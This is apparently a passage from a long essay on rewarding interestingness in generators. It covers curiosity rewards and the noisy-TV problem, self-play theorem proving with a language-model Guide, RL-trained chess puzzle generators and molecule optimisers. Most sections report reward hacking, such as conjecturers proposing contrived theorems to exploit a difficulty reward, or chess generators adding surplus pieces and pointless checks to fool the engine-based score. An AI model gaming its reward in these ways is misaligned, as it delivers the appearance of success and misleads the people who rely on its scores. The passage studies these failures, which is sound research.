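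Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and that of its two neighbours. They generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the final row from the starting row.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
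| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Unpredictable without much more computing | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three programs are almost identical and do the same amount of computation. Only rule 54 produced data on which the network kept improving, but a score based on entropy alone would have ranked rule 30 highest.

They also trained networks on Lichess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Ordinary entropy is the same in either order. Working backwards from the board to the moves is harder, and that format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the board first were better at evaluating positions but about equally good at solving puzzles. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure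 a network extracts, whatever that structure is about, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a given task.

High epiplexity does not guarantee interest either. Take a fixed list that assigns a random 20-bit number to each integer from 1 to 10,000, and a dataset of a million entries drawn from that list. A program needs about 200,000 bits to store the list, but storing it saves 20 bits on every entry, or 20 million bits in total. The best program therefore stores the list, which gives the dataset an epiplexity of roughly 200,000 bits, even though nobody would enjoy reading the list.

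Epiplexity would also be awkward to use as a score for a generator. It describes a whole dataset, so it doesn't rank individual puzzles, and estimating it requires a training run. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the usual estimation methods naturally gives a direct training signal for each batch that takes little compute.

### Surprise and the noisy television

Research on exploration had encountered the difference between noise and learnable structure much earlier. An agent moves through a simulated world while a network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the prediction error. This should send the agent towards places the network can't yet predict. One version of the reward is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened. Once the network predicts as well as possible, the average of −log p equals the entropy of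 what happens next, so the reward is highest where the world is most random.

This problem does not appear in many settings. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. One type of agent collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it was not rewarded for points. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated wall, which is harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use new sights and situations to lead players through a game. If so, surprise worked as a proxy because designers had already tied it to progress.

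They then built an environment to break the link. An agent started in a maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal, and could move forwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. Agents rewarded only at the goal never reached it, but those also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

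One of the tested designs came from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which aimed to prevent such distractions. The paper gives the example of moving leaves. A network that predicts pixels would never learn to predict their motion, so the agent would never stop watching them. The paper instead proposes predicting only the parts of a scene that the agent can control or that affect the agent. This rules out the leaves but not a television that the agent can operate. A generator with an entropy bonus resembles an agent operating that television, because its own choices produce all the unpredictability that earns the bonus.

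Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed an answer in 1991, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts. He suggested rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose the reward is the drop in a network's prediction error. If the error on some pattern falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.4, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, and they stop once the network has learned all it can. On a screen of random pixels the average error doesn't fall, so the average reward should be zero. Both the thoroughly familiar and the incomprehensible then earn nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of data, which shrinks with experience, from uncertainty due to randomness, which no amount of data removes. Rewards for novelty or prediction error mix the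 two, so as the agent learns, a growing share of the reward comes from noise.

Progress is easier to define than to measure. According to the 2017 paper with the leaf example, nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several attempts to do so in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on each visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well a network predicted the fixed patterns, averaging over five runs.

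| What the agent's reward was based on | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| How rarely it had visited a cell | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one learning step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true level of the noise | 1.74 |

A network that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error ended with a network that had learned almost nothing about the fixed patterns. This happened because the agent had spent nearly all its time among the random ones.

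Schmidhuber's idea did much better, but the simple one-step version still did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from a single noisy observation. A learning step on one random picture can lower the error on that same picture, which looks like progress even though the next picture will be just as unpredictable. In their own method, a second network learns to estimate how much error will remain at each cell, and the reward is the current error minus that estimate. This method performed best, but they have tested it only in a very small world with no obstacles, where random movement does unusually well.

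Learning progress and epiplexity are closely related. Bhaskara and Wang show that if later rewards count as much as early ones, an agent's total progress is the sum, over all its observations, of its error at the time minus its error on the same observation at the end of training. Finzi and colleagues use the same kind of sum to estimate epiplexity, with error measured in bits. So rewarding progress solves the television problem but not the arbitrary list problem, because the network would make steady progress until it had memorised the list.

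### Novelty and distance

Rewarding rare visits, which scored 5.59 in the grid, is one way to reward novelty. The agent gets the same reward for a patterned cell as for a random one if it has visited both equally often.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed in research on evolutionary algorithms, uses a distance instead. Burda and colleagues describe it as calculating some statistics of each new result and measuring the distance to the nearest earlier result. They also note that researchers in this area often found much more interesting solutions when they didn't optimise for performance alone. This supports using novelty, because a search that follows only a performance score can miss solutions that first require a step in an unpromising direction. But it doesn't show that a larger distance means a more interesting result.

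Feng and colleagues measured the distance between two chess boards by counting the edits needed to turn one board's text description into the other's. This roughly equals the number of pieces that would have to change. A generator can easily increase this distance without producing a new idea. If six pieces in a puzzle play no part in the solution, moving all six produces a board that is several edits away but contains the same puzzle.

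They therefore also compared the solutions, counting the edits needed to turn one line of best play into the other and dividing by the length of the longer line. Moving pieces that play no part in the solution no longer increases the measured difference, but other superficial changes do. If the notation gives each move as a starting square and a destination, such as g5g6, shifting the whole combination one file to the left, where the position allows it, changes every letter but no numbers. Up to half the characters then differ, although a chess player would see the same idea.

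Random noise scores very high on distance. A board with each square filled at random differs from any given board on 59 of the 64 squares on average. Even compared with the nearest of a million earlier random boards, it would typically differ on about 46 squares. A generator of random boards would never run out of boards far from all its earlier ones. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the equivalent problem for an agent. A television that flips between a few preset pictures may stop distracting the agent once the agent has seen them all, but one that shows an endless series of new pictures can distract it forever.

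Feng and colleagues limited this problem by setting minimum thresholds for a position's entropy and its distance from earlier positions. A position that passed the puzzle tests also had to exceed these thresholds, but exceeding them by more earned no extra reward. They explain that the entropy threshold penalises predictable positions without directly encouraging very unpredictable ones. This removes the incentive to keep moving towards noise, but all positions above the thresholds still get the same reward, including those that passed because of a few irrelevant pieces.

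A better distance measure would count only the differences that matter, but someone has to decide which ones do. This is the same choice as deciding how to blur the coffee cup, and it requires a judgement about the subject that can't be read off the statistics.

### Difficulty and contrived problems

A problem that a solver can barely solve seems more promising than one that is trivial or impossible. The chess score's test of counter-intuitiveness applies this idea, using a chess engine as the solver. Researchers have studied it in more detail in automated mathematics, where one network, the conjecturer, proposes theorems and another, the solver, tries to prove them. The conjecturer receives more reward when the solver has more difficulty, and the solver learns from the proofs it finds.

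Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, cite a recurring problem in which the conjecturer of such a system tends to produce artificially complex theorems that aren't fundamental. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, measured this problem in an unusually long training run. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The conjecturer received one unsolved target at a time and had to propose a related but simpler problem.

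The solver made eight attempts at each proposed problem. If s is the share that succeeded, the difficulty reward was

1 − s

except that it was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. The most rewarding problem is therefore one that the solver proves exactly once in eight attempts, which earns 0.875. Suppose a clear statement succeeds six times and earns 0.25. If adding irrelevant clauses confuses the solver so that it succeeds only once, the reward more than triples, although the mathematics hasn't improved.

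Something similar happened when the conjecturer trained on the difficulty reward alone. Its theorems developed long conclusions with many alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of conclusions in the target problems had that form, but the share among the conjecturer's rose to nearly 100%, and its average conclusion became almost ten times as long as the targets'. These problems scored well on the measure used in training. The solver could prove more of them than before, which gave it more material to learn from, but it did not solve more of the target problems as a result.

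Bailey and colleagues corrected this by adding a third network, the Guide, which scored each proposal from 0 to 1. It gave high scores to problems that were related to the target, had a simple conclusion and contained no redundant assumptions. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a hard problem with a low Guide score received little reward. With the Guide, both the length of the conclusions and the share containing "or" stayed close to those of the target problems.

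The Guide had a smaller effect on the actual goal than on appearance. The researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 percentage points, so this 1.6-point difference is only slightly above the method's uncertainty. The run with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which makes the advantage more believable.

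Three other versions help to separate the causes:

| Version | Outcome on the target problems |
|---|---|
| Difficulty reward alone, conjecturer sees a target | Worse than with the Guide, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Conjecturer sees a target but never learns | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than the version above |
| Difficulty reward alone, conjecturer sees no target | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

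A conjecturer that drifted towards contrived problems still helped more than a fixed one, whose problems the solver soon outgrew. Difficulty failed completely only in the version where nothing connected the problems to the targets. There, the conjecturer produced many problems that the solver found hard, but they did not help it solve the targets.

Difficulty also depends on the solver. In another run, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO. The solver's entropy collapsed and its eight attempts became nearly identical, so almost every problem had a success rate of 0 or 1. Both rates give the conjecturer no reward, and it stopped learning. The proposed theorems could have been as interesting as before, but the score could no longer rank them.

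Chen and Li propose a different correction, which measures the variety of the theorems instead of judging each one. They treat mathematics as a network in which related theorems are linked, and compare neighbouring theorems by diffusion similarity, which is high when random walks from both tend to reach the same places. A needlessly complicated variant that leads to no new part of the network should therefore add little variety, however different its text looks. Diffusion similarity compares theorems more meaningfully than counting edits does, but their result is theoretical and assumes that the conjecturer has some access to the network's structure.

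### A language model as judge

The Guide is a language model, and Bailey and colleagues' central hypothesis is that such models can judge whether a smaller problem is useful for reaching a goal. This is an attractive alternative to entropy, distance and difficulty because a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about what is clear, relevant or elegant, but its judgment is still a proxy score.

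They relied heavily on human judgement to build the Guide. They first did a long test run, looked through the generated problems for flaws, and rewrote the instructions so that the Guide would penalise the flaws they found. They report that the details of the instructions greatly affected the results. To that extent the Guide works like a guard, although a language model may also recognise variants of a flaw that a fixed rule would miss.

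In the main run, the average Guide score started high and stayed high over 200 rounds, and the problems continued to look normal. This is good evidence against obvious reward hacking over that period. Reward hacking could still appear under stronger optimisation, because the Guide didn't learn during training and the conjecturer was therefore optimising against a fixed scorer. If some strange kind of problem earns a high score by mistake, the earlier theory applies here too. Bailey and colleagues have a different concern about a fixed Guide. They expect it to be insufficient for the hardest problems because the kinds of problem that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on which proposals led to a solved target.

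That remedy is available because the target theorems provide an outside check. A theorem either has a valid proof or doesn't, so the researchers could see whether the problems the Guide rated highly helped prove the targets. Chess puzzles have no such target, so researchers would have to ask chess players whether a language model's ratings of puzzles are any good.

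## Controlled experiments on chess puzzles

Feng and colleagues trained their chess generator many times, varying the entropy bonus, KL penalty and filters between runs. Different settings led to different failures, which helps link specific failures to terms in the objective.

The generator was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 200 million parameters. The researchers kept the version with the lowest error on 44,000 Lichess puzzles they had held back from training. The error began to rise after about 15,000 updates. Longer training produced more boards that passed the puzzle tests, but also made the boards less novel.

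The researchers also tried three alternatives to the transformer, and two of them imitated the data better. MaskGIT, which fills in a masked board square by square, produced boards that passed both puzzle tests 0.40% of the time. The rate was 0.34% for a masked diffusion model, 0.22% for the transformer, and only 0.03% for positions from ordinary Lichess games. They still chose the transformer for reinforcement learning because it was simpler to implement.

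### The test for a single solution

A position could earn the reward of 1 only if it had a single solution, because several correct answers make a puzzle less satisfying. The test used Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. If Stockfish's main line led to checkmate within 15 moves, a program played through that line, always using the engine's preferred move for the opponent, and checked at each of the solver's turns that no other line led to mate.

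If there is no such mate, the program compares the chance of winning after the best move with the chance after the second-best. The gap has to be at least 0.5. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, rebuilt this test and give the formula that converts the engine's evaluation into a chance of winning:

w = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c)) − 1

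Here c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The result is close to −1 for a hopeless position, 0 for an equal one and close to 1 for an easily won one. If the best move leaves the solver three pawns ahead and the next-best leaves the position equal, the gap is just over 0.5 and the position passes. If the best move is worth ten pawns and the next-best four, the gap is only 0.32 and the position fails, because both moves win.

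In positions without a forced mate, only the solver's first move has to meet this standard. Lichess uses a stricter gap of 0.7 and ignores positions where the winning advantage is too small. Feng and colleagues dropped that condition, so a move that saves a draw in an otherwise lost position can pass too.

### Scoring counter-intuitiveness

The other test asks whether the solution goes against intuition. Feng and colleagues approximated intuition with a short engine search and the truth with a long one. Let V_t be the engine's evaluation after an amount of search t, and V_T its evaluation after the longest search. Feng and colleagues define three measures:

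gap = |V_T − V_0|

area = the integral of |V_T − V_t| from t = 0 to T

critical point = the smallest t at which |V_T − V_t| ≤ ε

The gap is large if the engine's early judgement was badly wrong, and the area is large if it stayed wrong for a long time. The critical point is when the evaluation comes within a small tolerance ε of its final value. A variant records when the engine first picks the move it eventually settles on. The researchers measured the amount of search in seconds, positions examined, and depth, which is roughly the number of half-moves the engine looks ahead.

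To choose among these measures and weight them, they collected 39 positions that they considered appealingly counter-intuitive and 45 that they did not, drawn from chess books, Lichess and early samples of their own generator. They then searched for the weights that best ranked the counter-intuitive positions above the others. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is calculated by going down the list, recording the share of counter-intuitive positions so far each time one appears, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. They checked the results on another 41 positions.

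| Score | Average precision, 84 tuning positions | Average precision, 41 test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Single solution or not | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Features of the position and search result | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus Stockfish's progress during the search | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus AlphaZero's progress | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The features in the middle row did no better than chance on the test positions. The difference between a shallow and a deep evaluation of the best move, the most direct version of the original idea, scored 0.32 on its own, which is worse than chance. The depth at which Stockfish first found the right move scored 0.74 on its own, the same as the best combination.

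The researchers chose the version without AlphaZero, DeepMind's own chess program. It was slightly ahead on the test positions, by 0.740 to 0.736, but a difference that small means nothing with 41 positions. Only two features kept a weight above zero in this version. In the form that Selkee and colleagues give, the score is

0.8 × (depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9. The last term lowers the score of solutions that begin by taking something valuable, since most players would consider those moves anyway. A position passes if its score is above 0.1. If the first move captures nothing, it passes when Stockfish first finds the move at depth 7 or later. If the move captures a queen, the depth has to be at least 13.

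Stockfish searches seven levels in a fraction of a second on a modern computer, so a seven-level search is not especially deep for it. Even so, only 2.25% of the Lichess puzzles with a single solution pass the test. The test selects positions that are unusually hard for this engine, which may or may not be hard for a person.

Feng and colleagues compared the score with Lichess user data on about 36,000 ordinary puzzles. The score had a correlation of 0.34 with a puzzle's difficulty rating but almost none (0.02) with its popularity, which Lichess calculates from users' votes. The researchers also cite earlier work by Iqbal, whose measure of beauty in chess didn't increase with the time an engine needed to solve a problem.

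One of the 45 bad examples in the tuning set was an early warning. It is a board with two white queens and four black knights. A human can see at once what is wrong with it, but neither term of the final score counts pieces. The labels could only change the weights of the available features, so tuning could not make the score penalize such boards in general.

### One puzzle, again and again

The first reinforcement learning runs used this score with an entropy bonus, but without the filters and KL penalty that the researchers added later. With a bonus coefficient of 0.01 or 0.02, the average reward climbed steeply after several hundred updates and approached 1, meaning nearly every board was a qualified puzzle. Entropy fell almost to zero over the same period because the generator was producing the same puzzle repeatedly.

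In this failure, the generator maximized the puzzle score while its outputs lost entropy. This could happen even if every board legitimately passed the tests. The score rated each board separately, so every copy of a board scored as high as the original.

Even under this objective, a generator that produced many different puzzles would have done better than one that repeated itself, because it would have had the same average score and a larger entropy bonus. The collapse is better explained by the learning process, which reinforces an output more often when it is already common, as in the idealised model of language models with several correct answers.

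The generator then began producing mostly illegal positions, and the average reward fell towards −2. Feng and colleagues describe this as a consequence of the collapse. A plausible mechanism is that when all the boards in a batch are the same, each one's score equals the batch average used as the baseline, so the score no longer keeps the weights from drifting. Once nearly all boards are illegal, the baseline is also close to −2, and the score still provides little signal for the updates.

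### Crowded boards

Raising the coefficient to 0.04 prevented the collapse, but the puzzle reward never exceeded 0. The generator put too many pieces on the board or packed them into dense clusters, and the positions lacked the strategic interest and natural flow that players expect.

Training began with an average reward near 0. The reference model's boards were illegal 0.93% of the time and qualified 0.22% of the time, for an average of about −0.016. So the crowding didn't help the generator pass the puzzle tests. Feng and colleagues think the crowding probably raised the entropy term, which fits the earlier calculation for an entropy bonus with no KL penalty.

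At the start of training, only about one board in 450 earned the puzzle reward, while every board could contribute to the entropy bonus. With a large entropy coefficient, training can therefore easily increase the total reward by raising entropy, long before the generator has produced many puzzles.

Favouring unpredictable choices crowded the board, but MaskGIT had the opposite problem. Its usual sampling method first fills in the squares whose contents it predicts with the highest probability. Any given square on a chessboard is most likely to be empty, so the method marked many squares as empty early, which made it more likely to mark others as empty too. The researchers had to choose the squares in random order to avoid a bias towards empty boards.

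### Different boards with the same tactic

No coefficient in these runs gave both a good reward and healthy entropy, so the researchers put conditions on the reward, one at a time.

The entropy filter, which withholds the reward from predictable boards, came first. On its own, it slowed the fall in entropy but did not stabilize training.

Next they required each puzzle to differ from other qualified puzzles, including ones from earlier batches. The program stored accepted puzzles and compared each new board with a sample of them. The new board had to be at least six edits away. With a suitable entropy threshold, this produced the first run in which both reward and entropy stayed stable.

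The curves looked good, but when the researchers inspected the puzzles by hand, they found boards that looked very different yet shared the same core tactic and solution. The generator was changing pieces that played no part in the solution and keeping the part that earned the reward. These changes increased the board distance, and each variant still earned the puzzle reward because it passed both tests, so neither metric revealed the repetition.

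They responded by also comparing the solutions. In the final version, a puzzle had to pass the board, solution and entropy filters, with the entropy threshold at 0.6. Training then remained stable for 5,000 updates, and a high share of the puzzles were both qualified and different from earlier ones.

The researchers compared up to six moves of the main line to measure novelty in their evaluations, but this was too strict for training, so the solution filter compares only the first move. Two puzzles with the same idea can therefore both pass if the key move starts or ends on a different square, and two unrelated ideas that begin with the same move count as duplicates.

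When Feng and colleagues kept the filters but froze the generator's weights, the rate of new puzzles gradually fell towards zero, because a fixed generator mostly revisits regions whose puzzles are already in the store. With training switched on, each region becomes less rewarding as the store fills up, so the generator keeps moving to new ones. They therefore describe their method as a continuing search, in contrast to ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims to settle on one best policy.

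Reusing each batch for four rounds of updates made the reward highly unstable, so the researchers used each batch once. In the longest runs, beyond about 5,000 updates, reward and entropy began to swing in opposite directions. They interpreted this as the generator alternating between scoring well and satisfying the entropy filter, since small changes in the weights could switch it from one to the other.

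### Keeping the boards realistic

The filters dealt with repetition. Feng and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the boards close to positions from real games. The penalty gave some protection against entropy collapse, even without the filters.

The KL penalty had to be strong enough to offset the entropy bonus. In runs with a bonus coefficient of 0.03, a KL coefficient of 0.01 let entropy surge above 1.0 per token, the level seen earlier with the crowded boards. A KL coefficient of 0.03 prevented the surge, lowered the divergence and made out-of-distribution boards less common. This is consistent with the flattening formula, which raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1/4 at the lower KL coefficient and 1/2 at the higher one. The lower power preserves much less of the reference model's preference for ordinary boards.

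The researchers also used real puzzles to anchor the generator. They ran their two tests on the Lichess data and added the roughly 100,000 puzzles that passed to the store. At a pass rate of about 2%, these were nearly all the qualifying puzzles available. Each update then mixed 16 positions from the store into the generator's own batch. This lowered the KL divergence further, although the score already favours the real puzzles in the store.

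The generator produced unrealistic positions with more of some piece than a game starts with, such as two white queens or three black knights. Pawn promotion makes these positions legal, but they are rare in ordinary play and players tend not to like them. They needed their own rule because, without one, their share passed 30% and was still rising.

These surplus pieces raised both the puzzle reward and the entropy, unlike the crowding at a coefficient of 0.04, which never brought the reward above 0. A smaller entropy bonus would therefore not have removed the incentive to add them. The formula for the puzzle score suggests why they raised the reward. More pieces usually mean more possible moves, so Stockfish has more lines to examine and may find the right move later, and the score counts that delay as counter-intuitiveness.

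With the guard against surplus pieces, the share fell to about 5%. Some remained because a board caught by the guard scores 0, the same as any other legal non-puzzle, and so is penalized much less than an illegal one. The guard also withholds the reward from natural positions in which a pawn has already become a second queen.

### Pointless checks

Even within the piece limits, the generator sometimes exploited the engine by making positions artificially complicated. For example, it let the losing side give a series of meaningless checks. The winning side has to answer each one, but they don't change the result.

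Suppose a quiet move wins by force, but the opponent can insert three useless checks before the end. The win is then six half-moves further away, and the engine may need a deeper search before it prefers the quiet move. That would raise the critical depth and therefore the counter-intuitiveness score. For a human solver, the idea is the same, with some routine moves added.

In one of the researchers' examples, White wins with a bishop move and Black can only postpone defeat with a few checks. White can escape the checks by walking the king across the board, but Stockfish may take several seconds to evaluate this as winning. The researchers put other positions that are hard for engines in a separate section of their puzzle booklet. They suspect the number of pieces slows the engine in those positions because it has to evaluate many lines.

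Feng and colleagues say that the filters and realism measures helped against reward hacking in general, but they don't report any measured fix for the checks. Surplus pieces are simple to count, but checks are harder to filter because rejecting every position with checks from the defender would also reject many excellent puzzles. A useful filter would have to distinguish checks that matter to the idea from those that don't, which is close to the judgement that the score was supposed to replace.

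For future work, they suggest including engines that imitate human play, such as Maia, in the score. A shallow Stockfish search is a poor model of what a person overlooks. If the score compared the solution with the moves people tend to play, a delay caused by irrelevant checks might count for less.

### What the repaired generator achieved

Feng and colleagues report that with all the repairs, the share of generated boards that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. The share for the Lichess puzzles is 2.1%.

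Nearly all the improvement in the score came from counter-intuitiveness. The share of boards with a single solution fell slightly, from 23% to around 20%. Since 2.5% of boards pass both tests, about one in eight single-solution boards is counter-intuitive by the engine's measure, compared with 0.93% before reinforcement learning and 2.25% among the Lichess puzzles. The generator's overall yield is similar to that of Lichess only because Lichess has already selected its puzzles for having one solution.

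Reinforcement learning's gains were therefore almost entirely on the measure that surplus pieces and pointless checks can inflate. The additional puzzles may still be good, and players in the researchers' study rated a selection of them more fun than typical Lichess puzzles. But the yield alone doesn't show whether a puzzle contains a surprising sacrifice or merely takes a long time to calculate.

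The threshold also affected which kinds of puzzle the generator produced. Three checkmate patterns were missing from the output: Anastasia's mate, the hook mate and the double bishop mate. The researchers found that no Lichess example of these patterns had passed the counter-intuitiveness threshold. The reward therefore gave the generator no incentive to keep producing them, although players have long enjoyed them.

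### A diffusion model with two different rewards

Selkee and colleagues, a team from Aalto University that includes two of the original Google DeepMind researchers, repeated the experiment with a different generator and a different aim. They wanted to let users request puzzles by tactical theme, such as a fork or a rook endgame. Their masked diffusion model has 268 million parameters, reveals the tokens in no fixed order, and takes the requested themes as an additional input.

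They rebuilt the puzzle tests as closely as they could. Their version passes 2.22% of Lichess puzzles, compared with 2.14% for the original, so the two projects' puzzle rates are roughly comparable. They also trained the model to produce the best move along with the board. This raised the share of boards with a single solution from 39% to 44% but hardly changed the puzzle rate.

They then tried reinforcement learning twice, both times with a KL penalty, an entropy bonus, diversity filters and the guard against surplus pieces. The table gives the average distance from each output to the most similar other output.

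| | Before reinforcement learning | Run v1 | Run v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 43.7% | 38.0% | 66.2% |
| Counter-intuitive, among those | 0.93% | 2.23% | 0.36% |
| Passed both tests | 0.41% | 0.85% | 0.23% |
| Single solution and requested theme | 22.4% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| Distance between boards | 11.70 | 15.15 | 12.12 |
| Distance between solutions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Run v1 resembles the original experiment. Counter-intuitiveness improved, uniqueness did not, and the puzzle rate doubled. The boards became much more varied, but their solutions became slightly more alike, a milder form of the problem Feng and colleagues found when they filtered on board distance alone. Selkee and colleagues attribute the larger board distances to a strong entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.2, twice that of the KL penalty.

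The run eventually collapsed. Board distances began to fall rapidly after 3,000 updates, and the distance between solutions dropped sharply after 4,500. The uniqueness rate jumped at the very end, which Selkee and colleagues attribute to the collapse. A generator that keeps repeating one valid puzzle would have a uniqueness rate near 100%, so a rise in that rate alone doesn't show progress. The figures in the table come from update 3,500, before the worst of the collapse.

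For run v2, they chose parts of the best move at random and required the generator to build a position around them. Different requested moves require different solutions, so the generator can't satisfy them all with a single puzzle. They trained this run for 25,000 updates without real signs of collapse, with the bonus and penalty coefficients both at only 0.03. The share of boards with a single solution and the requested theme almost doubled, but the puzzle rate fell from 0.41% to 0.23%, well outside the margins of error.

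The rewards help to explain the contrast. In both runs a legal board that failed a filter earned 0. A board that passed earned

v1: 10 × counter-intuitiveness score (or 0 if that is negative)

v2: 1 + 20 × counter-intuitiveness score

In v1, a board with a typical score of 0.008 received a reward of 0.08, and one at the threshold of 0.1 received 1, about 12 times as much. In v2, the same boards received 1.16 and 3, a factor of 2.6. V2 gave a fixed reward of 1 to any acceptable board with a single solution, and such boards were far easier to find than counter-intuitive ones. Raising the share of such boards from 22% to 42% adds about 0.23 to the average reward, while doubling a puzzle rate of 0.41% adds less than 0.01.

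In run v2, the average counter-intuitiveness score rose from below 0.0075 to above 0.0085 among boards with a single solution and the right theme, but a smaller share of boards with a single solution passed the threshold. Both can happen because the average is less than a tenth of the threshold, so it mostly reflects boards that are far from passing.

In an invented example with numbers close to the measured ones, 10 of 1,000 boards score 0.15 and the other 990 score 0.006, so the average is 0.0074 and 1% pass. If training leaves only 4 boards at 0.15 but raises the other 996 to 0.008, the average rises to 0.0086 and the pass rate falls to 0.4%. Selkee and colleagues likewise infer that the scores became more concentrated.

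Under the formula, a generator could raise its reward and its average score by replacing captures with quiet moves, without making any solution harder to find. If Stockfish finds a move at depth 1 and it captures a queen, the board scores −0.084 and its reward in v2 is −0.68, which is lower than the reward for failing a filter. If an equally obvious move captures nothing, the board scores 0.016 and its reward is 1.32. Replacing captures with quiet moves may account for part of the rise in the average score.

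Too much else changed between the two runs to attribute all of the difference in their results to the reward. Run v1 drew its themes from the Lichess data, while run v2 used a more varied list that the researchers wrote. Short tactics are almost never counter-intuitive, so a list with more of them would lower the puzzle rate under any reward. The filters and coefficients also changed. Selkee and colleagues name both the conditioning and the reward as likely reasons v2 differs from the original experiment.

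They consider v2 the more useful generator despite its lower puzzle rate, because its solutions are more varied and users more often get the theme they asked for. However, the solution filter accepts two puzzles even if their best moves differ only slightly, and the researchers report that puzzles on similar themes still share similar ideas even when their main lines differ.

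## Controlled experiments on molecules and crystals

Chemistry has gold-standard measures that don't depend on taste. Researchers can calculate the energy of a crystal, or make a molecule and measure what it does, to check whether a proxy score still predicts these results after a generator has optimised it.

Proxy scores are hard to avoid here too. *Deep learning for molecular design* (Elton, Boukouvalas and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of 10²³ to 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, and chemists have made only about 10⁸ compounds of any kind. Learned predictors are orders of magnitude faster than traditional computational chemistry, but each bad proposal they fail to reject wastes supercomputer or laboratory time.

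### Long carbon chains

An early test for molecule generators was to maximise a score called penalised logP. LogP measures how oily a molecule is. It is the logarithm of the molecule's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, divided by its concentration in water when the two liquids are in contact. The penalised version is

logP − difficulty of synthesis − penalty for large rings

Each carbon atom added to a chain makes the molecule oilier and raises logP by roughly the same amount. A plain chain has no rings and is easy to make, so the penalties barely grow. The score therefore keeps rising as the chain grows, and the highest-scoring molecule is about as long a chain as the program allows.

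*Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (Brossard, Frigo and Dehaene, 2021) compared the top three molecules from several methods with the training data, a set of about 250,000 drug-like molecules. It estimated how typical these molecules were of the data using log-likelihoods, where higher means more typical. One estimate used standard chemical descriptors, such as weight and number of rings, and the other used features from a neural network.

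| Source | Best score | Log-likelihood, descriptors | Log-likelihood, network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4.52 | −37 | 291 |
| GCPN (reinforcement learning) | 7.98 | −101 | −226 |
| MRNN (reinforcement learning) | 8.63 | −44 | −125 |
| GraphAF (reinforcement learning) | 12.23 | −286 | 130 |
| SMILES LSTM (hill climbing) | 11.87 | −164 | −171 |
| Search with a fixed generator | 5.42 | −36 | 427 |

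Most of the methods had learned to repeat one pattern many times. GraphAF produced molecules with up to 40 rotatable bonds, while no molecule in the data had more than 10. All three reinforcement learning methods included a step meant to keep their outputs realistic. MRNN and GraphAF were first trained on data, and GCPN used a second network trained to distinguish its molecules from real ones. The hill-climbing method failed in much the same way without reinforcement learning, so the cause is strong optimisation of this score rather than one particular algorithm.

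The last row shows the method Brossard and colleagues proposed, which never trains the generator on the score. It deletes the last few atoms of a molecule, has the generator regrow them, and accepts the result if the score rose. If the score fell, it accepts the result with probability exp(change in score / T), where T is a temperature. If the generator had learned the data perfectly, the results would follow the same distribution as the best generator under a KL penalty, with T in place of β. The search was also short (ten runs of 50 steps), which by itself limits how far the results can move from the data.

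### Strings of carbon and nitrogen

Docking programs are a more serious attempt to measure what drug designers want. They estimate how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein by trying it in different positions in a pocket of the protein. *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (Ghugare, Miret and colleagues, 2023) used docking scores for five proteins to train three kinds of network that write molecules as text.

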